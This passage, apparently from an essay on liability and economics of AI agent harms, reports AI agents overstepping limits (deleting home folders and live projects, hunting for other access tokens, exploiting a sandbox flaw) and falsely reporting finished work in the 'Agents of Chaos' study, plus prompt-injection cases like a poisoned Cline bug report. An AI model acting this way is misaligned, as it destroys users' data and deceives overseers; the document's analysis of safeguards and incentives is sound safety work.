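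Newer models are usually harder to trick, but not always. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent tests, although its additional safeguards closed the gap. So a vendor can't assume that switching to a newer model will make its product safer. The risk also depends on how an attack arrives, and agents do much of their reading through tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly through chat, but more often when attacks came through tools and outside content.

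There is less evidence on destructive acts that nobody requested. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that training can reduce the problem, but not how often it still occurs. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals".

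Anthropic had also described overeager behaviour in the system card for Opus 4.6, the model Cursor was running when it deleted PocketOS's data. In one example from its engineers' article, which closely resembles the PocketOS case, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic therefore knew of the general danger, and a vendor could have learned of it by reading the card.

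Better training makes bad commands rarer in every product that uses the model, but something else has to stop the ones that remain.

### What the vendor can do

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said the deletions most often happened when users had enabled full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or automatic review. He said the model tried to change the setting that records where the user's home folder is, so that it could use a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

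Claude has made similar mistakes, according to two Tom's Hardware articles. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a mix-up between variables, which happened after Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the developer to an older model.

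A vendor can foresee a kind of mistake that models from two companies have both made. The vendor could add a fixed rule, effective with any model, that stops the agent from deleting an entire home folder. Few users would miss that ability. The rule would need to act on the files themselves, because a check on the wording of commands could miss a deletion inside a script.

In *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the tool layer a major "risk-amplification point" because it turns a mistaken or manipulated output into a real action. They match each of 14 types of attack to a part of OpenClaw, and place irreversible actions taken without confirmation in the tool layer. Their list covers only OpenClaw's components, so we can't tell from it whether improving the model would be cheaper.

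Sandboxes offer stronger protection, but they take work to maintain. Anthropic's engineers write that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network or host access breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also fail to contain an agent. An outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. VentureBeat describes a test in which researchers planted a document in a folder connected to Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. The agent then sent private files out through an internet address that its sandbox allowed.

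Anthropic's auto mode is an attempt to get some of the protection with less upkeep. It works in two places:

1. A probe scans incoming material, such as web pages and files, for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent reads the text.
2. A second model, called the classifier, checks risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous command is safe. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever the quick check has flagged.

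If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

In Anthropic's tests, the complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

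Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. When Apollo tried again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did. The comparison is only suggestive, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

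The classifier seems to add little cost. Anthropic says it uses few extra tokens and no longer charges Claude Code subscribers for them. It also says business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the customers who chose to adopt it may have been more productive anyway. The engineers' version of the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, so a vendor whose product is a thin layer over another company's model could buy a similar check without training a model.

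Vendors also control how their products reach customers. In early 2026, an attacker planted an instruction in a public bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline used an agent to sort these reports, and any user of the code-sharing site GitHub could trigger it. The attacker combined this weakness with others to get a malicious package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Even careful customers could hardly have prevented this, but Cline could have restricted who was able to trigger the agent.

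### What users and outside services can do

Only the user knows which files matter and which accounts the agent needs. Willison's "lethal trifecta", which Krebs on Security also discusses, can help the user decide what access to give. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. A user who gives the agent a separate email account with nothing private in it removes one of these conditions, usually at no cost.

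James Wilson, the enterprise technology editor of the security show *Risky Business*, told Krebs on Security that he would not run OpenClaw without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules, but he thinks many people simply start it on their laptop. Wilson already has the skills to set up these precautions quickly, while a beginner might need days to learn them.

For example, Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found that some OpenClaw users had made the program's control panel reachable from the internet. If the installation was badly configured, a stranger could read every password and access key the agent used, read months of private messages, and impersonate the owner. A cursory search found hundreds of these servers. There may be more, and the search doesn't show how many were attacked.

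A user who deliberately opens an agent's control panel to the internet is responsible for that choice. But developers can protect every new installation with one change, such as making the program refuse outside connections until its owner sets a strong password. OpenClaw now takes a similar precaution by accepting connections only from the same machine by default, so the user is to blame mainly when they have overridden that setting.

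Even an expert may struggle to control an agent with instructions alone. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. A remote stop button would have been more useful than her instruction, and only the software's developers could supply one to every user.

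Cloud hosts and storage companies can often make mistakes reversible. They can issue keys that work for only one task, delay permanent deletion and keep old versions where the agent can't erase them. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, which protects customers from every brand of agent and from their own faulty scripts.

### "Agents of Chaos"

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when OpenClaw agents have wide powers and deal with many people. Two of the six agents ran Claude Opus 4.6, and four ran Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Each agent had its own virtual machine, storage and email account, and took part in Discord group chats. The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted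 with them for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to break them.

In the resulting 11 case studies, some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, carried out destructive system commands or accepted false identities. One agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its entire email program. In several cases, agents reported they had finished a job when they had not.

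Those false reports weaken the argument that users should supervise their agents, because an owner who is told that a confidential file is gone has no reason to check. The vendor seems better placed to prevent the identity failures, since software can verify who sent an order more reliably than a model can judge from a display name. But OpenClaw's developers assume one trusted operator per installation, and the researchers put the agents in chats with several people. An owner who also puts an agent in a group chat takes on some of the risk.

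The study can't show how common these failures are, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples. They also report failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help send emails under a false identity. They placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, so the study shows what can go wrong without a vendor's safeguards but doesn't test how well those safeguards work. Newer rivals to both models have appeared since February 2026, when the study was under way.

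### Two deletions as tests

The fullest account of the 48,000-file deletion is *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer had asked Claude Code to update a copy of a project on a Windows computer. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the developer expressly told the agent to leave the original alone.

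An existing script could not update the duplicate in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 directory junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project. Of the 55,550 deleted files in its log, 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 were the developer's working files. The script also damaged the local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

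Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and the developer has since deleted the post, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes. The account is detailed enough to compare the possible safeguards:

- **A better model** might have written a script that removed the links without following them.
- **An approval prompt** would probably have failed. The user would have seen a request to delete an old copy, which was part of the job, and would have had to spot an error in how the script handled links. Anthropic's classifier might have missed it for the same reason.
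- **A sandbox** would have worked only if it limited the agent to the duplicate. One that allowed changes throughout the live project would have let the script continue. Claude Code's built-in sandbox wasn't available anyway unless the developer had installed WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.
- **A recent copy on another machine** would have reduced the loss to whatever had changed since the last upload.

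SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup. The criticism was fair, because a programmer who already uses Git can upload a copy with one command, often for free. The user could therefore have avoided a *permanent* loss most cheaply. Anthropic was better placed to prevent the deletion itself, since it supplied both the model that wrote the script and the software that ran it. It could make the operating system enforce the user's instruction to leave the original alone, or save a snapshot before any mass deletion.

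William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier. On 4 November 2026, he asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's apology for its "carelessness", but the apology is no better evidence of the cause than the confession in the PocketOS case. Nobody has disclosed which Claude model or product he was using.

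The deletion would not have happened if Claude had been allowed to change only the old notes. It was reversible because Dropbox keeps earlier versions of files and, as Cross points out, Claude could not access that history. Baude could protect his files by keeping them in an ordinary storage service, without foreseeing the accident or understanding how an agent works. The same service also protects them from his own mistakes.

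A similar service might have failed if the agent had also been able to sign in to the Dropbox account and erase the old versions. A backup is cheap protection only if the agent can't reach it, and PocketOS's ordinary backups were within reach.

### Whether approval should shift responsibility

Anthropic's data suggest that people often don't read approval prompts carefully. Its engineers first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and its August 2026 article gives a figure of 97%. This weakens the argument a vendor might make that a user who approved a command has accepted its consequences.

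A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The August article also describes a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers did a coding task in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved.

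Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers also became less alert as they worked, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, but users would still have faced all the interruptions. The testers might have been more careful with their own files, and Anthropic was promoting a product that reduces the need for prompts. Even so, the gap is too large for a vendor to treat a routine click as proof of informed consent.

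Users pay more attention to some requests than others. They reject only 3% of permission prompts, but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Plans come up less often and describe the whole job. A vendor that asks only about rare and important decisions may therefore get answers that users have thought about.

Blaming the person who clicked makes them what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human, who may have had little control. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, although a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled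 a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed.

A user who approves a script with a hidden error in how it handles links is in a similar position, as is an office worker whose vendor tells them to watch for suspicious behaviour. VentureBeat reported that Willison called such advice unfair to people who aren't programmers.

Switching off a safeguard is different, because the user makes one deliberate decision and gets something in return. It is also common. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

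The vendor's best argument is that these users knew what they were doing, especially if they typed a flag containing the word "dangerously". The users' best reply is that the vendor could predict they would bypass the checks because it had made the safe setting so tiresome. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

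The reply is weaker once the vendor offers a safe setting that people find tolerable. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Someone who turns it off today has rejected a fairly convenient safeguard, whereas a year ago they might only have been trying to get their work done.

An approval should count heavily against the user if the prompt named the target and the consequence in terms the user could understand, and if the software had not already shown the user 50 trivial prompts. Disabling a safeguard should count against the user only for harm that the safeguard would probably have stopped. A user's consent affects only the user's own claim, because a stranger whose server the agent damages did not approve the action.

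### Which party for which harm

| Kind of harm | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental deletion on the user's machine | The vendor | Narrow write access, protected folders, recoverable deletion |
| Accidental deletion at a cloud host | The host, then the vendor | Delayed deletion and limited keys; a check before the request leaves |
| Permanent loss after either kind of deletion | The user, especially a business | A separate backup that the agent can't reach |
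| Secrets leaked through prompt injection | The model provider and the vendor together | A more resistant model; limits on where the agent can send data |
| Strangers using an exposed control panel | The vendor, unless the user overrode a safe default | Local connections only, and a required password |
| A break-in at a third party that the user didn't request | The vendor and the model provider | Network limits and a check on actions; training against overstepping |

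The evidence that the vendor is best placed to prevent harm is strongest for accidental deletion. Different models make the same mistakes, and the vendor can stop many of them with fixed rules added once for all its customers. A backup is the best protection when those rules fail. It is reasonable to expect a company with a live database to have one, but less reasonable to expect it of someone who bought an agent to tidy their photographs.

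Backups don't help with leaked secrets, because nobody can take back a password that an attacker has already copied. Prevention therefore matters more for leaks, and the July test suggests that it depends heavily on the model. A vendor that chooses a weak model to save money is responsible for that choice, as long as the provider has published figures that allow a fair comparison.

It is least clear who can prevent the harm most cheaply when an agent breaks into a third party's system. The victim can fix known weaknesses in its own system, but it can't see the agent's permissions or retrain the model. A user who never asked for the intrusion may not learn of it until afterwards. That leaves the product vendor and the model provider, and published tests rarely show how much harm each could prevent and at what cost. Providers report attack rates in detail but seldom report what it cost to lower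 them, and most small vendors publish neither the rates nor the costs.

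## Why too little is spent on security

The party that could prevent an accident most cheaply won't necessarily do so. Suppose a vendor could add a safeguard to its agent for $10,000 a year, and that this would cut the yearly chance of an accident costing $1,000,000 from 2% to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall from $20,000 a year to $5,000. The safeguard is worth adding because it saves $15,000 a year, which is more than it costs.

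If the vendor bears only 20% of the losses, though, it saves just $3,000 and turns the safeguard down. A share that low is realistic, because liability caps limit what customers can recover and many outsiders have no claim. The safeguard pays for itself only if the vendor bears at least two-thirds of the losses.

Full strict liability might not be enough either. A vendor with $400,000 in assets can't lose more than $400,000, however large the judgment. The safeguard then saves the vendor only 1.5% of $400,000, or $6,000, so the vendor still won't pay for it.

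### Costs that fall on others

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. His best evidence was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

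Someone who has to prove why an agent deleted a folder is in much the same position as those European bank customers, because the vendor holds most of the evidence. The presumptions in the EU's new Product Liability Directive shift part of the burden of proof to the vendor, but only for private users.

Users also create risks for other people. Anderson credits the economist Hal Varian with observing that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but not even $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon or Microsoft. Likewise, an agent's owner has good reason to pay for a backup, but much less reason to pay for limits that keep the agent out of a stranger's server.

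Software companies have another reason to put security off. A program often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching is hard for customers, so the company that wins the market early may keep it. Anderson considered it rational in such a market to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Companies also want to attract outside developers, who dislike security controls that make their work harder.

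OpenClaw fits part of this description. It gave users a powerful agent with few restrictions, and *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary James Li, reports that more than 260,000 people had starred it on GitHub by March 2026. But its creator gave it away, so he wasn't protecting revenue. Switching may also be easier for users of agents than it was for users of Windows, since a Cursor customer can change models in a menu.

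### Buyers who can't judge security

Customers could solve much of the problem by paying more for safer agents, if they could tell which agents were safer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen when buyers can't judge quality, using the example of used cars, whose owners know their quality better than buyers do.

In his model, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2 units. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. If the price falls, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car left is still worth less to a buyer than the new price, so no cars are sold.

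Anderson used a simpler version of this model to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. A demonstration shows a customer that an agent can book a flight, but not how it responds to an instruction planted in a web page. If two agents look equally good and cost $20 a month, a vendor that spends $5 of that on safeguards can't easily raise its price to $25. It must accept a lower profit or cut the safeguards. Unlike the seller of a used car, a small agent vendor may not know how secure its own product is.

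Guarantees can help, as Akerlof recognised. In the opening example, a promise to pay for any accident in full would cost a vendor with the safeguard $5,000 a year on average, and a vendor without it $20,000. A customer could treat the promise as evidence of quality, provided the vendor had the money to keep it. The standard contracts cap liability too low to provide such evidence.

Independent testing is another remedy, but it matters who pays. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor pays the evaluator. Anderson pointed out that this encourages vendors to look for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions. He preferred the older American scheme, in which the government evaluated the products it intended to rely on.

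### Relying on someone else's precautions

When several parties can protect the same system, each may leave the work to the others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways their efforts can combine. The agent examples below are illustrations.

| How efforts combine | Example with an agent | Who determines how safe the system is |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort: everyone's work adds up | The provider trains the model to resist planted instructions, and the vendor filters them | The party that gains most per dollar spent |
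| Weakest link: the lowest effort counts | The vendor and the user both hold the same access key, and a thief needs only one copy | The party that gains least per dollar spent |
| Best shot: the highest effort counts | Either the cloud host or the user can keep a copy of the data | The party that gains most per dollar spent |

Suppose each party gains *v* if the system works and pays *c* for each unit of effort, and one more unit raises the chance of success by *P′*. In the total effort case, a party acting alone stops when *v* × *P′* = *c*, ignoring what its work is worth to everyone else. The best level of effort for two parties together is higher, where (*v*₁ + *v*₂) × *P′* equals the lower of their two costs. In Varian's model one party does all the work and the other does none. The party that does the work may even be the one with the higher cost, because it has more to gain.

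The opening example shows the same problem. If a court would make the vendor pay 60% of the loss and the model provider 40%, the safeguard saves the vendor $9,000 and the provider $6,000. Neither will spend $10,000 on it alone, although together they would gain $5,000 from it. They could share the cost by contract, but a small vendor on standard terms has little chance to negotiate.

Varian finds that the right liability rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine. When security depends on their total effort, it works to hold the party with the lowest cost of prevention liable for the others' losses. When it depends on whoever does the least, strict liability generally fails because one party's extra work is wasted unless the others match it, so the court has to set a standard of care for each party. This supports holding the vendor liable for a deletion it could have prevented alone,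 and holding both vendor and user to a negligence standard when a thief steals a key that either might have exposed.

### Vendors too poor to pay

The vendor with $400,000 is "judgment proof", meaning that it can't fully pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company takes too little care and may also enter a business it should stay out of. A two-person vendor might launch an agent whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, because bankruptcy limits what the founders can lose.

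He found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A strictly liable vendor that buys the safeguard still pays for the accidents that remain. Under negligence, a careful vendor owes nothing, so the safeguard removes its whole expected liability. For the vendor with $400,000, that is worth 2% of its assets, or $8,000, which is closer to the safeguard's $10,000 price but still below it. A vendor with just over $500,000 would buy the safeguard under negligence, but under strict liability it would need about $667,000. The comparison assumes that courts reliably recognise omitting the safeguard as careless, which is optimistic for a technology this new.

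Shavell's model treats precautions as requiring only effort. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reached the opposite ranking for precautions that cost money. Here the correction is small, since subtracting the $10,000 from the vendor's assets lowers the strict liability threshold by about $3,000.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A regulator could simply order someone to provide a minimum level of safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled what happens when two companies contribute to the same product. A general-purpose developer builds the technology, and a specialist, for which they also use the word "wrapper", adapts it for a particular use. The game has four steps:

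1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make the technology.
4. The specialist can make it safer still. If either company drops out, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, revenue rises in line with the product's final safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. Suppose the companies split revenue equally and all the other constants equal one. If the developer brings safety to *b* and the specialist raises it to *s*, the developer earns *s*/2 − *b*² and the specialist earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *b*)². Their best choices are then:

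| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist only | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

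A minimum of 0.40 makes the product less safe, even though the market already delivers 0.50. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even without its help, so it stops investing, takes half of a slightly smaller revenue and makes a higher profit. The specialist does all the investing and keeps almost nothing. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, while a lower one changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type in which the companies share the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist will reduce safety.

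Rules that bind both companies can leave both better off. Each would gain if the other invested more in security, but neither can rely on the other to do so unless the law requires it. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third.

A rule that applies only to wrappers is therefore dangerous when its standard is slightly below the level of safety the market already provides. A demanding standard raises safety but can leave the wrapper's maker with no profit. In an extended version of the analysis with one developer and three specialists, a rule that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

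The economic model leaves out accidents and lawsuits, and it assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which Akerlof's buyers can't do. If safety earned the developer nothing, it would invest nothing without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce its investment. The economic model also assumes that the specialist can replace whatever safety the developer leaves out. That is reasonable for accidental deletion, which a vendor can often block with its own code, but less so for prompt injection, where the choice of AI model matters a lot. A developer that sells its own agent, as Anthropic does, also has a separate reason to keep its AI model safe.

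EU law regulates product vendors, and the AI Act also covers model providers. But the providers' safety duties mostly concern systemic risks, so in an ordinary case of an agent deleting files, the EU may be closer to the specialist-only rows of the table than the text of its laws suggests.

### What companies disclose

Vendors rarely publish what they spend on securing agents, so the evidence of underinvestment is indirect. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by 31 December 2025. It found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. It found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the agents. A project summary, *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026), adds that developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and that 23 showed no evidence of outside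 testing.

Customers therefore lack the information they need to reward a careful vendor. It is harder to tell whether the vendors were careful, because Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and a company can run tests without publishing them. They also left out safety features of the underlying models, so a product that adds little to its model could score badly even if the model provider had published a long report. Still, they gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies offered substantive comments. A vendor with good results and customers who cared about them would have had a reason to reply.

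A more recent study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), examines what companies tell their investors. It covers 9,001 incidents in which AI caused harm and 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For 1,901 incidents, the study could compare a company's filings before and after the event. In half of these (950), the company mentioned that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

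American securities law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to outsiders belongs in a filing only if it threatens the company's finances, for example through a lawsuit or lost sales. Consistent with that rule, companies seldom tell investors about harms they can't be made to pay for. They had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

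More encouragingly, the undisclosed share of incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Incidents in which agents delete files or leak passwords also fall into the category that companies disclose best. Meta's annual report of January 2026, for instance, names prompt injection as a risk of AI agents. But a company can name a risk in a filing at almost no cost, and Allmendinger and colleagues measured disclosure, not spending on prevention. Their sample also excludes companies that weren't registered with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and most makers of thin agent products are far too small to appear in it.

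### Reputation and large customers

Some companies improve their security without waiting for a court, as Railway did after the PocketOS incident. Publicity has improved safety in other industries too. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings.

Reputation gives a company the most reason to spend on security when it expects to be in business for years and customers can trace failures to it. Crane's post about PocketOS named Cursor and Railway, and millions of people could read it. But a small vendor can close and start again under another name. And if an agent leaks a password that a thief uses six months later, the victim may never connect the theft to the agent.

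Large customers can partly solve the lemons problem, because they have staff who know what to ask. Many won't buy business software until they have seen an independent audit report and the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. If the vendor responds by fixing code that all its customers use, smaller customers benefit too. But a bank may negotiate a private version with tighter settings, which doesn't protect a hobbyist on the standard plan. And the usual audits examine how a company controls its own systems, so they may barely cover how its agent responds to a malicious email.

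The largest software companies spend heavily on security. In 2021, Microsoft promised $20 billion over five years. Yet in 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service, and a US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft then assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security work. Both sides can cite this history, because the public failure led to a large investment, but only after customers had been harmed and the earlier spending had left serious gaps.

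### Whether insurance can help

An insurer has a direct interest in the safeguard. If it covered the whole $1,000,000 loss and ignored its own expenses, it would charge the vendor $20,000 a year without the safeguard and $5,000 with it. The vendor would then spend the $10,000 on the safeguard to save $15,000 in premiums.

However, the vendor with $400,000 has little reason to buy the policy. It expects to pay $8,000 a year without insurance or the safeguard, but would pay $15,000 with both. As Shavell explains, much of the premium would cover losses that the vendor's victims would otherwise bear.

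A law could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to make insured parties more careful when insurers can observe their care, and less careful when they can't. If the premium is $20,000 with or without the safeguard, full insurance reduces the vendor's financial incentive to add it from $6,000 to zero.

An insurer can easily check whether an agent's sandbox is on by default or whether deleted files go to a recovery folder, but it is much harder to judge how a model will behave after its next update. Li says the risk is hard to price because agents leave a thin audit trail and the same request can produce different behaviour each time. Claims can also fall under different kinds of policy. In Li's examples, an agent that leaks its credentials creates a cyber claim, while one that sends a binding settlement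 offer to the wrong person creates a claim for professional errors. A company may need both policies, and may discover a gap between them only after an accident.

Some insurers are excluding AI altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. The Verisk clauses may make little difference when an agent deletes data, because general liability policies commonly exclude electronic data anyway. An exclusion in a professional liability policy could hurt a vendor much more.

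Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than the insurer expected. If an agent had always made one disastrous mistake in 100,000 jobs, the policy might not pay for that mistake, since the agent would be performing as expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own security standard. This is the closest of the three to meeting the conditions of Shavell's model, because the insurer inspects the precautions before it sets the price.

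Insurers most fear a failure that affects many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not handle one AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 vendors like the one in the example, each with the safeguard. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 50 a year, costing $50 million, and will rarely see more than 75. Now suppose all the vendors use the same model, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in it causes an accident at every vendor. The average cost is still $50 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer owes $10 billion, which premiums of $50 million a year can't cover.

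Real agents fall between these extremes. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which makes simultaneous failure plausible. Differences in vendors' tools and permissions would limit the damage, since a sandbox in one product may contain a flaw that wipes a disk in another. An insurer can also limit how much business it accepts from users of any one model, but if every insurer did so, compulsory cover might be impossible to buy.

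### Insurance compared with the alternatives

The table shows how each remedy would affect the vendor with $400,000.

| Remedy | Does the vendor add the safeguard? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | No, it saves only $6,000 | Bankruptcy limits what the vendor can lose |
| A minimum standard that requires the safeguard | Yes, if an authority enforces it | The regulator must know which safeguard to require |
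| Compulsory cover, with the safeguard checked | Yes, its premium falls by $15,000 | Insurers may refuse to sell the cover |
| Compulsory cover, with no check | No, it saves nothing | The vendor has less reason to take care than before |
| The model provider pays what the vendor can't | Yes, if the provider insists on it | The provider may refuse to serve small vendors |

A minimum standard, such as the secure defaults in the Cyber Resilience Act, suits precautions that experts already understand. It works even if the vendor is poor, and it doesn't require anyone to price the risk. But a vendor that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining accidents, so it may sell a product that does more harm than good, as Shavell argued about safety regulation in general. Requiring every vendor to hold $1,000,000 in assets instead would exclude small companies whose products are worth far more than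 the $5,000 a year of harm they might cause.

Holding the model provider liable brings in a party with more money. If the provider had to pay the $600,000 that the vendor couldn't, the safeguard would save the provider $9,000 a year. That saving isn't quite enough to justify buying the safeguard itself, but the provider could require vendors to add one before they get access to the model. Proposals for strict developer liability rely partly on this kind of pressure. The provider is also the only party that can repair a flaw shared by thousands of products, so it is the natural party to bear that risk. However, even a large provider might be unable to pay for the worst case, which would recreate the judgment-proof problem on a larger scale.

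These remedies can support one another. A standard that required vendors to keep detailed logs and use safeguards that outsiders can verify would give insurers much of the information they now lack. Compulsory insurance would then be more likely to reward careful vendors, and insurers could better tell which losses came from a vendor's settings and which from the model.
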